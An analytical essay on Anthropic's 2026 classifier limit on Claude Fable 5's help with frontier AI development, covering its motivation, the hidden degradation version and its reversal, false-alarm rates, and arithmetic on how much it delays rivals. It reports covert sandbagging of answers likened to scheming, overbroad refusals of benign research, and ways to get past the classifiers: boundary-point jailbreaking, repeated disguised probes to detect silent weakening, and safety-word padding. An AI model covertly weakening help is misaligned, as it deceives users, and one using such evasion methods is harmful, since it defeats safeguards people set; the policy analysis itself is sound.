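# Restricting AI models' help with AI research to slow the spread of advanced capabilities

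## Why limit a model's help with AI research

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that acquires its abilities by training on data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. The best known are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then write prose and code, operate software and work through long tasks with little supervision. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

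These companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of designing, training and testing new AI systems. Anyone who pays for access to a frontier model can also use it to work on building a rival.

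A developer or a government may therefore want to withhold some of this help, in the hope of slowing capability proliferation, the spread of advanced AI abilities from the first developers to many others. An assistance limit is any rule or technical measure that reduces what a model will do for users working on AI research. The usual measure is a classifier, a separate automated check that sorts requests and can block or redirect them. Sending a request to a less capable model instead of refusing it is called fallback. Anthropic put an assistance limit on its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

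### What a model contributes

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into stages: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (including writing the code and gathering the data), running them, and analysing the results. AI systems can help at every stage, though the evidence is much better for some kinds of help than for others.

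Code is the clearest case. Training a large model requires software that feeds data to thousands of chips, splits the calculation among them and recovers when a machine fails. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days. Companies outside the AI industry get this kind of help too. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used DeepMind's coding agent, AlphaEvolve, to double the training speed of one of Klarna's largest models.

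Models also run experiments. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so this is good evidence that models can search for a solution but weaker evidence that they can run a research programme. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a broader attempt, in which one system worked on model architecture, training data and learning algorithms, starting from the published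 human literature.

It is less clear how much AI can help with chip design. According to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a system called Design Conductor 2.0 started from a research paper and designed, by itself, a chip specialised for AI calculations (an accelerator), in this case for running language models. The same survey warns that tests on AI accelerators remain scarce. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, a Berkeley researcher is similarly cautious and still sees a lot of human guidance in the work. Help with chips also takes longer to speed up research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction, while developers can use a software improvement in their research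 almost at once. For a limit meant to matter within a year or two, help with code and experiments is therefore more important than help with chips.

Finally, models produce training data. Some of it is examples they write for other models to learn from. They also attempt math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and training can then reward the successful attempts. Fable 5 learned partly from data generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with it.

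### Four routes by which capability spreads

A developer that uses a frontier model as a research assistant gets work from it, such as a working data pipeline or the results of fifty small experiments, but doesn't acquire the model's own abilities. This work improves the developer's next model only as far as the developer has the chips, data and staff to use it.

Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities more directly, by training another model on its outputs. The copier typically sends the original model a very large number of questions and collects the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and gives the example of a copy that will help with a biological weapon because nobody trained it to refuse. If the copier then publishes the copy, no single government can control those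 abilities.

A third party can also obtain the model itself. Anyone with enough hardware and the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers produced by training, can run it without permission. Thieves may steal the weights, and some developers publish them, in which case the model is called open-weight. A classifier on the original company's servers can't block requests to copies running elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, that the company's security standard still did not cover attacks by nation states.

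Capabilities also spread through ideas, which travel in papers, in conversation and with people who change jobs. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning skill learned by practice that is hard to write down in full, and it moves mostly with the people who have it. A competitor can also learn something just from seeing what a new model can do. Anthropic takes the spread of ideas seriously enough to withhold evidence from the public. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's stated reason was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders could read METR's conclusions but much less of the evidence for them.

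An assistance limit restricts only a model's use as a research assistant. It does not address stolen weights or departing employees, and distillation needs a different kind of detection because a distiller's questions may have nothing to do with AI research. Anthropic therefore lists distillation attempts and frontier AI development as separate targets for its classifiers. The two can overlap when a user asks a model to write training data for a new model. The user is getting research help, and is also distilling if the new model picks up the old one's abilities from that data.

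### The argument in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic explained why it worries about other developers' speed in section 6.1 of its February 2026 *Risk Report*, four months before it introduced the limit. The report assesses the chance that Anthropic's own models contribute to a catastrophe and finds the risk low in each category. But section 6.1 adds that by building powerful models, Anthropic may enable others to build them sooner. Those models would carry risks like Claude's, and their developers might not have comparable safeguards. Anthropic could therefore increase the overall danger even if the direct risk from its own models stays low.

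The argument holds only if other developers move faster because of Anthropic and at least some of them are less careful. Anthropic lists four ways it speeds them up: distillation, leaks of intellectual property, competitors' inferences from studying its models, and a general stimulus to the industry (commercial success draws in investment, and large orders for computing capacity lead suppliers to build more of it). The list does not include use of Claude as a research assistant, yet the system card cited section 6.1 as the motivation when Anthropic introduced its limit on that use in June. Mowshowitz reports that the next risk report, out by August, does count other developers' use of Claude in their AI work among the ways Anthropic accelerates them.

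The case for a limit holds despite this omission, because a reckless developer with a powerful model is equally dangerous however it developed the model. But the omission affects how much a limit can be expected to achieve. Section 6.1 does not estimate how much each source contributes to the acceleration, and if investment and inferred ideas account for most of it, cutting off research help would leave most of the problem in place.

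Anthropic is also openly unsure that acceleration is bad. A footnote to the section gives reasons on both sides. Faster progress may raise risk because:

- researchers get less time with models that are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet capable enough to be very dangerous;
- developers get fewer rounds of practice with safety measures before the models become very strong;
- the rest of the world has less opportunity to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it.

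It may lower risk because:

- democracies keep their present lead over authoritarian states;
- advanced AI is more likely to come from something like today's methods, which in Anthropic's view mostly avoid the kinds of training most likely to produce dangerous goals;
- advanced AI arrives before computing hardware is as plentiful as it could be, and very plentiful hardware could make later progress even faster and the imbalances of power worse.

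These considerations concern the pace of AI development in general, and they apply differently to a limit that slows only the developers behind the leader. If the leader continues at full speed, researchers get no extra time with the intermediate models, and governments get no extra time before the first very powerful system arrives. They do gain time between that first system and the many that follow it. The point about democracies is a reason against slowing everyone, but it favours a limit that mainly affects developers in authoritarian countries. A limit on all outside users also affects developers in other democracies, so it provides only part of that benefit.

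### Slowing followers and slowing the frontier

Discussions of assistance limits often conflate these two aims, as does Anthropic's own wording. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the original June text at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. That text opened with "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", which is a worry about the frontier, but the measure it introduced restricts outside users. In the revised system card, Anthropic first expresses concern about "the overall pace of AI development" and then narrows this to other developers whose safeguards may be weaker.

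Slowing followers widens the gap between the leading developers and the rest, while slowing the leaders narrows it unless the followers slow down too. A company can try to slow followers on its own by changing what it sells, but slowing the leaders is much harder. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that a slowdown would probably be good if it worked, but that it could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. A pause by one laboratory would do little more than change who the front-runner is. A real pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) thinks even this understates the difficulty, because Anthropic's essay never mentions China, without which he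 considers a global pause out of reach.

Anthropic's public position has since moved towards the second aim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of frontier AI development, and the company refers to his call in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its practice so far fits the first aim better. In August 2026 it disclosed Model 2, which was stronger than any model it had released, and kept it for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

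One argument for the limit is that slowing followers gives the leader time to be careful. A developer with a long lead can stop to fix a problem, while one with a rival a month behind probably can't. But if the leader doesn't use the time that way, the limit mostly concentrates power. Chan, Winter and colleagues worry that very fast progress could let one company or state out-think and out-execute everyone who might check it, and they note that the spread of capabilities could help preserve those checks. Mowshowitz says developers push harder when they are behind, and he thinks the effect on OpenAI is already large. A wider gap could therefore make followers work harder, which would cancel some of the delay.

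### Export control, and three tests for any limit

Governments were trying to slow the spread of technology long before AI companies were, mainly through export controls. A government lists controlled items, mostly goods, software and technical information with military uses. A firm may need a licence to send a listed item abroad, and officials grant or refuse it according to the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The rules also cover intangible know-how, which is technical knowledge passed on through speech, writing, code or services. An engineer can export a design by emailing it abroad, and under US law can sometimes do so by showing it to a foreign colleague in the same building (a deemed export). An AI model's help with research is more like know-how than like physical goods such as chips. Export controls and limits on access to AI models overlapped in June 2026,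 when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

The same three tests apply to company limits and export controls. One is enforceability, or whether the rule makers can detect and stop what the rule forbids. Customs officers can inspect a shipment, but a company that limits assistance has to judge a request largely from its text. Code for spreading a training run over many chips looks much the same whether it comes from a rival company or a university group.

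Another problem is leakage, the share of restricted help or knowledge that still reaches the people the rule is meant to keep it from. Users may split a forbidden job into innocent-looking pieces, switch to another company's model or an open-weight one, or work out the answer unaided. When one company imposes a limit alone, switching seems the most serious of these, because it requires no deception or particular skill. A rule that leaks may still be useful if its makers only wanted a delay, but they then have to show how long the delay is.

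The last test of a limit is its effect on open research. Academics, safety researchers and small companies use many of the same methods as the developers a limit is meant to slow, so they may lose help, abandon a topic or stop publishing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push decision-makers into restrictions that are "overly broad or unenforceable". Reducing one of these faults tends to worsen the other. A classifier that catches more disguised requests will usually block more innocent ones, and a rule narrow enough to spare university groups makes it easier for a rival to pose as one.

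## Anthropic's limit on help with frontier model development

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, but different safeguards. In the launch post, Anthropic listed three subjects that classifiers would flag: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would always see a notice. Anthropic disclosed a fourth subject, frontier model development, only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the omission from the launch post misleading because the list there seemed complete.

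### The hidden version

Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier model development, but Anthropic would weaken the answers without telling the user. Anthropic's three examples of such work were pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares data and feeds it into the first, longest stage of training), the infrastructure for spreading a training run over many machines, and AI chip design.

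The original text, which Willison quotes, lists three ways to weaken an answer. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction the user never sees. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations while it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra parameters, which the company can switch on for only some requests.

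Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Affected users would see a normal-looking answer from Fable 5. If the code ran slowly or the advice was mediocre, they couldn't tell whether the cause was the limit or an ordinary model failure.

Weakening one skill without side effects was apparently difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the limit made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of apparent distress, and that the version it launched did not increase those signs. That version ran for a few days at most, so there is little outside evidence of how much it degraded the answers.

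The hidden limit was also in tension with another part of the same system card, where Anthropic assesses the risk that Claude might undermine research inside other AI companies on its own initiative. Anthropic counts the limit as reducing this risk, because rivals have less reason to use a restricted model for important work. But a model that secretly gives a rival worse research help is doing a mild version of the same thing on its maker's orders. The LessWrong post similarly compares the limit to "scheming", safety researchers' term for a model that appears cooperative while it pursues a hidden goal. The post argues that it makes little difference to the user whether the hidden goal belongs to the model or to the company. It adds that holding back help from competitors is far from plotting against humanity, and its main concern is the precedent.

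### The reversal

Safety researchers and critics of Anthropic's closed models began objecting within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who had most recently led open-model work at the research institute AI2, said the policy painted Anthropic as "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, said people working on cancer or Alzheimer's disease would find that the model got worse at the AI part of their work.

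Anthropic apologised late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. It revised the system card to match on 11 June, a day before the US export order raised the separate question of whether foreign nationals could use the model.

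Under the revised design, users see different responses depending on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers the request and a notice identifies the model. For companies that connect their software to Claude through the programming interface (API), the request is blocked and they receive a machine-readable reason. They can opt in to having an Opus model answer automatically. Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

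A test in the system card gives some idea of how much help a user loses in the fallback. The model has to speed up the training of a small language model, and its score is the average speedup over roughly 30 attempts. Mythos 5 (Fable 5 with relevant safeguards lifted) reached about 70 times, compared with about 33 times for Opus 4.8. Part of that gap arose because Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements (its predecessor, Opus 4.7, reached about 51 times). A user who kept prompting Opus 4.8 to continue might therefore lose less than half of the help.

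### Why a visible limit is broader

Anthropic said it originally hid the safeguard so that it could release the model sooner, with very few false alarms. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target. When Anthropic announced the visible version, it warned users to expect more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

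Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning as the real one. He points out that a visible downgrade lets anyone test what triggers the classifier. Someone who wants help with a forbidden task can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, and can automate the process. The LessWrong post cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that evolves prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. It found ways past Anthropic's classifiers that worked across many requests. The obvious defence is to flag a wide margin around the real target so that lightly disguised requests still get caught, but this also flags many innocent requests.

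Hiding the limit removes the clear signal, but attackers can still probe it. A commenter on the LessWrong post described one method. The attacker first sends a few hundred openly forbidden requests to learn what weakened answers look like, then disguises the requests and treats any answer no better than that baseline as a refusal. It helps to choose a problem that is scored numerically and on which the attacker's laboratory already has a better result than anything published.

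Another commenter replied that this takes many requests if the model does its best work only occasionally. Suppose Fable 5 at full strength finds an excellent solution to a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the weakened version never does. With a visible notice, the attacker learns from one request whether a disguise worked. Without one, the attacker needs about 29 attempts per disguise to bring the chance that an unrestricted model would have failed every time below 5% (0.9 to the power of 29 is 0.047). Anthropic may also notice a pattern in that many suspicious requests. But honest users who want the model's best work will repeat requests too, which makes the attacker somewhat harder to detect.

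So the hidden version was probably harder to get around, but by less than it first appears, and its advantage shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. A well-funded rival can pay for thirty attempts and compare them with private results. A doctoral student usually has neither the money nor the results, and is more likely to trust a weakened answer.

The LessWrong post also raises a question that Anthropic's explanation doesn't answer. If silent weakening resists attack better, it would seem most useful against requests for help with hacking or biological weapons, where a single success could do more harm. Yet Anthropic chose visible fallback for those requests from the start.

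Mowshowitz's own objection to the hidden version is that it would worry many more people than it affects. If the limit weakens the answers to 0.03% of requests, but people worry about 3% of theirs because they suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd, he thinks the worry does more damage than the weaker answers. He would prefer a visible downgrade, even in ten times as many cases, because "You can't have people nervous to talk to your model."

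### How many flagged requests are real targets

In both versions, real targets are rare, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent requests. Suppose, using illustrative numbers rather than Anthropic's data, that one request in 10,000 is a real target, and that the classifier catches 95% of targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests. Out of a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 targets and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. About 9% of the flagged requests would be real targets.

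The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Innocent requests wrongly flagged | Requests flagged per million | Real targets among them | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,094 | 95 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,095 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.02% | 295 | 95 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 195 | 95 | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, the classifier flags 295 requests per million, which is almost exactly the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic estimated for the hidden version. If the assumed number of targets is right, about two in three of the requests that Anthropic secretly weakened were innocent. But the number of targets is a guess, and if they made up one request in 4,000, almost 80% of that same 0.03% of traffic could be real targets. Readers therefore can't infer much about accuracy from the share of traffic affected unless Anthropic also publishes how many of the flagged requests were real targets.

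On the same assumptions, the visible version's flags are less often correct. If it triggers on 0.3% of traffic, the tenfold increase that Mowshowitz says he would accept, about 3% of the flagged requests are real.

False alarms from a classifier for frontier model development also fall mostly on people doing other kinds of machine learning, and hardly ever on someone asking for a recipe. Suppose 1% of all requests concern machine learning and all 1,000 false alarms in the main example fall on them. Then the classifier wrongly flags one in ten of these researchers' requests, even though the overall false-alarm rate is one in a thousand.

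Judging accounts would work better than judging single requests, because a company training a frontier model would trip the classifier repeatedly, which is much stronger evidence than one flag. But a determined developer can spread its work over many accounts. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's main target was foreign adversaries, and he considers terms of service and bans on individual accounts almost useless against them.

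### What outside researchers lose

In the revised system card, Anthropic says its classifiers target frontier development narrowly and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. According to the LessWrong post, however, the border between frontier development and other AI research is "extremely blurry, if it exists at all". For example, a safety research group has to build a pretraining pipeline to find out whether removing certain texts from the training data makes a model safer. Work on the later stages of training and on interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers) also uses much of the same code as commercial development.

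While the limit was hidden, this uncertainty was enough to put people off even without any requests being weakened. The post describes first-day conversations with many friends in safety research, almost none of whom could work out whether their projects would trigger the limit, which made them very reluctant to use Fable 5. One interpretability researcher, probably joking, said the model worked for him as long as he mentioned safety every few words and never used the word "improve". If this does work for him, a rival developer could use the same method to get around the limit.

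The visible version drew complaints about particular requests. One LessWrong commenter was downgraded while checking possible mathematical errors in a published machine-learning paper. A reader of Lambert's newsletter triggered a flag by asking why so few people had followed up a little-known 2012 paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, a way of training a system to plan at several levels. Neither request looks much like building a frontier model, but these anecdotes don't show how often this happens, and users can't always tell which classifier was responsible. The biology classifier was also clearly oversensitive. Understanding AI was downgraded for asking "What is protein?", though the same question worked normally a day later.

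At launch, the classifiers together disrupted some uses more than others. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, nearly 21% of Fable 5's attempts hit a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 finished them instead. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

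Mowshowitz replies to these complaints that Anthropic was never going to release Fable 5 without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time is using Opus all of the time. This is a good answer for a researcher who asks only whether the release made them worse off, since even a blocked request gets the help that was available the week before. It is less reassuring for safety research as a whole, because if a more capable model speeds up most other work and safety researchers can't rely on it, they fall behind the systems they are trying to study.

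The loss of trust is harder to measure. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned", and that he could no longer trust the best model in the world in his own field. Mowshowitz replied that every AI company already weakens or blocks some answers in ways users can't see, so the dispute is only about degree. He is right that no model is free of hidden restrictions, but Anthropic's were a larger breach of trust than he acknowledges, because they singled out particular requests and made the help look like the model's best effort. A general reluctance to write violent fiction, by contrast, affects everyone who asks and is easy to notice.

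The secrecy also kept users from reporting false alarms, because they couldn't see them. According to the LessWrong post, such reports led to much of the past improvement in Anthropic's classifiers. The post also raises the concern that Anthropic could have widened a hidden limit over time without outsiders noticing. Testing the model became harder too, because when an outside laboratory got a lower score than Anthropic had published, nobody could rule out the limit as the cause. Visible fallback largely solves these problems. Anthropic now invites users to flag mistakes within its apps and gives API customers an appeal form.

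In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert agreed that he could now test Fable 5 in his own work and know when it was restricting him. He wrote that he had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, but that the silent manipulation had reduced his trust in the company more than a plain restriction would have. He did not think the reversal had fully repaired the damage.

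The reversal doesn't resolve the concern about concentrated power, which doesn't depend on whether users see a notice. The LessWrong post compares withholding Fable 5's help from academics, open-source developers and other laboratories to pulling up a ladder. It also objects that a few people at one company moved AI research overnight from an ordinary use of the model into the same category as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Neyshabur thinks concentrating these capabilities slows science and is bad for humanity overall. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using the model for its own frontier research.

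### Safety or competition

Ball's sharpest criticism was that the policy strengthens the argument that AI safety has been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic itself calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in the system card's section on model welfare.

That phrase is evidence of how some people inside Anthropic thought about the limit, but it is inconclusive. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, so anyone enforcing that ban might call it a rule on competitive use. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had both motives and that the commercial one is legitimate too, since a company may reasonably refuse to let customers use its product to build a rival. But he faults Anthropic for so insistently presenting the measure as purely about safety, and thinks this added to the distrust.

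A better argument is that Anthropic published its worry about accelerating others four months before it introduced the limit, so it did not invent the concern to justify it. Blocking 0.03% of traffic also seems unlikely to bring a large commercial gain, unless that traffic includes the few companies that could become serious competitors, which the limit is meant to catch.

The design of the limit fits the competitive explanation more easily than the safety one. The safety argument is about developers who lack adequate safeguards, but the classifier sorts requests by task, regardless of who the developer is. A company with an excellent safety record gets the same downgrade as one with none, while Anthropic remains free to use the model. Part of this has an innocent explanation, because a classifier can't assess a developer's safety practices from a request. But Anthropic could assess those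 practices some other way and make exceptions.

Mowshowitz notices another tension in how Anthropic judges the model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls well short of its formal threshold for dangerous automation of AI research. It saw no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress, and it did not think the model was close to replacing its senior researchers. Yet it considered the same ability dangerous enough to keep from other developers. Both positions can be right, because the threshold is very high and Anthropic says the model already gives substantial help with well-defined engineering tasks. That help could be valuable to a competitor long before the model can replace a researcher. But then the case for the limit rests on moderate, ordinary usefulness, which a company worried about competition would also want to withhold.

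The evidence is too weak to single out either concern about unsafe developers or a wish to protect its lead as Anthropic's motive, because both would lead to nearly the same rule. The exceptions would differ, though. A company concerned only about unsafe developers should be willing to give full access to people who pose little risk, provided it can identify them at a reasonable cost, while a company protecting its lead has less reason to.

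### Vetted access for researchers

Lambert proposed such an exception after the reversal. He wrote that Anthropic should have set up a programme to give researchers in the wider AI community, including academics and people at non-profit organisations, access without the safeguards. He thinks the only valid objection concerns verifying customers' identities, as banks do before opening an account. More broadly, he argues that science can't advance inside a single institution because it depends on many independent people testing each other's ideas, and they need good tools to do so.

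Anthropic was already using vetted access in other fields. It planned to widen access to Mythos 5 through a trusted access programme, and the system card describes one for biologists with specific beneficial projects. With vetted access, the classifier can keep blocking a broad range of requests from the public, because the people it most often blocks by mistake can get access through vetting. In the illustration above, exempting the machine-learning researchers who cause most of the false alarms would greatly increase the share of flagged requests that are real targets.

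AI research is harder to vet than biology in one respect, because checking a researcher's identity and intentions doesn't stop their published results from spreading the abilities that the limit is meant to contain. Even a trustworthy AI researcher may publish a better training method or the weights of a capable model, whereas a biologist who uses the model to develop a vaccine can normally publish the result without giving anyone a weapon.

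Access would therefore be easiest to justify for people who study existing models or train small ones. A programme could admit groups whose computing budgets are far too small for a frontier model, which would cover most academics. Lambert's own work is a harder case. He considers the open model Olmo a great success for open science, but people who build models like it need help with pretraining and distributed training, and they release the results to everyone. Identity checks cannot resolve the disagreement over whether releasing such models makes AI safer, as Lambert believes, or undermines the purpose of the limit.

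### The limit since June

Anthropic has kept the limit but changed its description. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page that also covers the later Fable 5.1, says the company blocks a narrow set of frontier development tasks. The examples are now distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and developing kernels for "certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small, highly tuned program that performs one calculation on a chip. Pretraining pipelines are no longer listed, but both lists are only examples, so Anthropic may still block them.

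Kernels for unusual chips would matter most to developers who can't get standard chips or don't use them. Limiting help with these kernels fits Anthropic's reported focus on foreign adversaries, since the US restricts chip exports. The limit could also affect academics and start-ups that work on alternative hardware.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A researcher who asks an innocent question about a large codebase can trigger a block because of a training script it contains. After a fallback, the conversation stays on an Opus model until the user switches back, and the block may recur because the original request is still there. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before trying again. This is reasonable advice after a false alarm, but editing a blocked message is also the first step of the probing that Anthropic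 was worried about in June.

Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier development classifiers block before the model has produced any output. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for such blocks in other categories. If Opus then answers the request, the user pays separately for that answer but receives a credit towards the cost of reprocessing the conversation.

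This charge probably doesn't deter a serious rival. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), a 2,000-token probe costs two cents, so 10,000 probes cost $200. An honest user with 200,000 tokens of code in the conversation would pay $2 for one false alarm, before any discount for text already processed. The charge is therefore largest for users with long, complicated projects, and an attacker can keep it small by sending short probes.

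Anthropic justifies charging in these categories by saying that they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. The help page gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how low the rates are. In the system card for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a safety researcher from building distributed training software is not a false positive, because Anthropic intends the classifier to block that work, so the rate can be low even if many harmless projects lose access.

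Progress in the other categories is easier to see. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but kept restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the cut suggests that the original safeguards were much broader than Anthropic later thought necessary. For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports fewer false positives in Fable 5.1 than in Fable 5 at launch, but gives no rate.

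Anthropic has announced no programme through which AI researchers could apply for an exemption, although they can report a wrongly blocked request. In contrast, with Fable 5.1 it offered vetted life scientists a less restricted version through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and said a similar arrangement for cybersecurity would follow. By the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it had expanded both programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On the help page, Anthropic also mentions opening up access for biology and defensive cybersecurity, but not for AI research.

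It is less clear whether the limit applies to Fable 5.2. The help page covers only Fable 5 and 5.1, and when introducing Fable 5.2, Anthropic says it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards but doesn't mention frontier development. This omission is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the limit, since the launch post for Fable 5 didn't mention it either.

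## How much a limit could slow other developers

How long an assistance limit delays a rival depends on how much slower the rival works without the restricted model and how soon it can get an equally good model from someone else. Nobody has measured either directly, but simple arithmetic can show how much AI would have to speed up research for a limit like Anthropic's to delay a rival by more than a few weeks.

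### A model of the delay

AI speeds up some parts of a project, such as writing and debugging code, but does little for others, such as waiting for a long training run to finish. Let f be the share of the project's unaided time that AI can speed up, and s be how many times faster that work goes. With AI, the project takes (1 − f) + f/s of its unaided time. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer.

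As an illustration, suppose a model does half of the work on a rival's project (f = 0.5), and that the best model speeds up that half five times while the fallback speeds it up three times. The project then takes 0.60 of the unaided time with the best model and 0.67 with the fallback. If it takes 12 months with the best model, it takes 13.3 months with the fallback and 20 months with no model. The limit therefore delays the rival by 1.3 months, because the fallback still saves 6.7 of the 8 months that the best model would save.

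Leakage shortens the delay further. If 30% of the restricted work still gets the best model's help, for instance through disguised requests, the project takes 12.9 months. A narrow limit also shortens the delay. The 13.3-month figure assumes that the limit covers everything AI can speed up, but Anthropic says its classifiers target only a few kinds of work. If those kinds make up a fifth of the work AI can speed up, the project takes 12.3 months, a delay of about eight days.

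The delay also stops growing once another company sells an equally good model without the limit, even if the original model stays limited for years. In each month on the fallback, the rival does what would have taken 0.9 months with the best model, so it loses 0.1 months. If an equal model appears after four months, the rival has lost 0.4 months, or about 12 days.

The next table varies f and keeps the speed-ups at five and three times. Every row describes a project that takes 12 months with the best model.

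| Share AI can speed up (f) | Overall speed-up with the best model | Months with the fallback | Months with no model | Months lost if an equal model arrives after 4 months | Months lost if it arrives after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25× | 12.5 | 15.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.67× | 13.3 | 20.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5× | 15.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.6× | 17.1 | 42.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

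The delay depends on f and s only through the overall speed-up that each model gives, and there is more evidence about overall speed-ups than about f or s separately. At f = 0.5, the best model makes the whole project 1.67 times as fast as unaided work and the fallback makes it 1.5 times as fast, so the delay is 11% (1.67/1.5 ≈ 1.11). The best model's overall speed-up also limits how much time a rival can lose. If that model makes research less than twice as fast, a rival that loses all AI help still works at more than half its previous speed, so it loses less than two months while it waits four months for a substitute.

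### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is probably computing power. When a developer is short of chips, a faster assistant mostly produces a longer queue of experiments waiting to run. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by researchers who tested AI agents on unpublished research questions, argues that with enough bottlenecks like this, even a hundredfold speed-up of some of the work would barely change the overall pace. If a model speeds up half the work a hundredfold (f = 0.5), the project goes just under twice as fast. Replacing that model with one that speeds up the same work fiftyfold would make the project take only 1% longer.

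The US restricts chip exports, so the foreign developers that Anthropic reportedly had in mind often have the fewest chips, which suggests a low f for them. But AI can also reduce the computing each experiment needs. In Anthropic's test of speeding up the training of a small model, the code ran roughly 70 times as fast. That figure can't be used for s because it doesn't measure how much faster a researcher worked, but it does mean that the same chips could run many more experiments of that kind. Developers short of chips might value such help the most.

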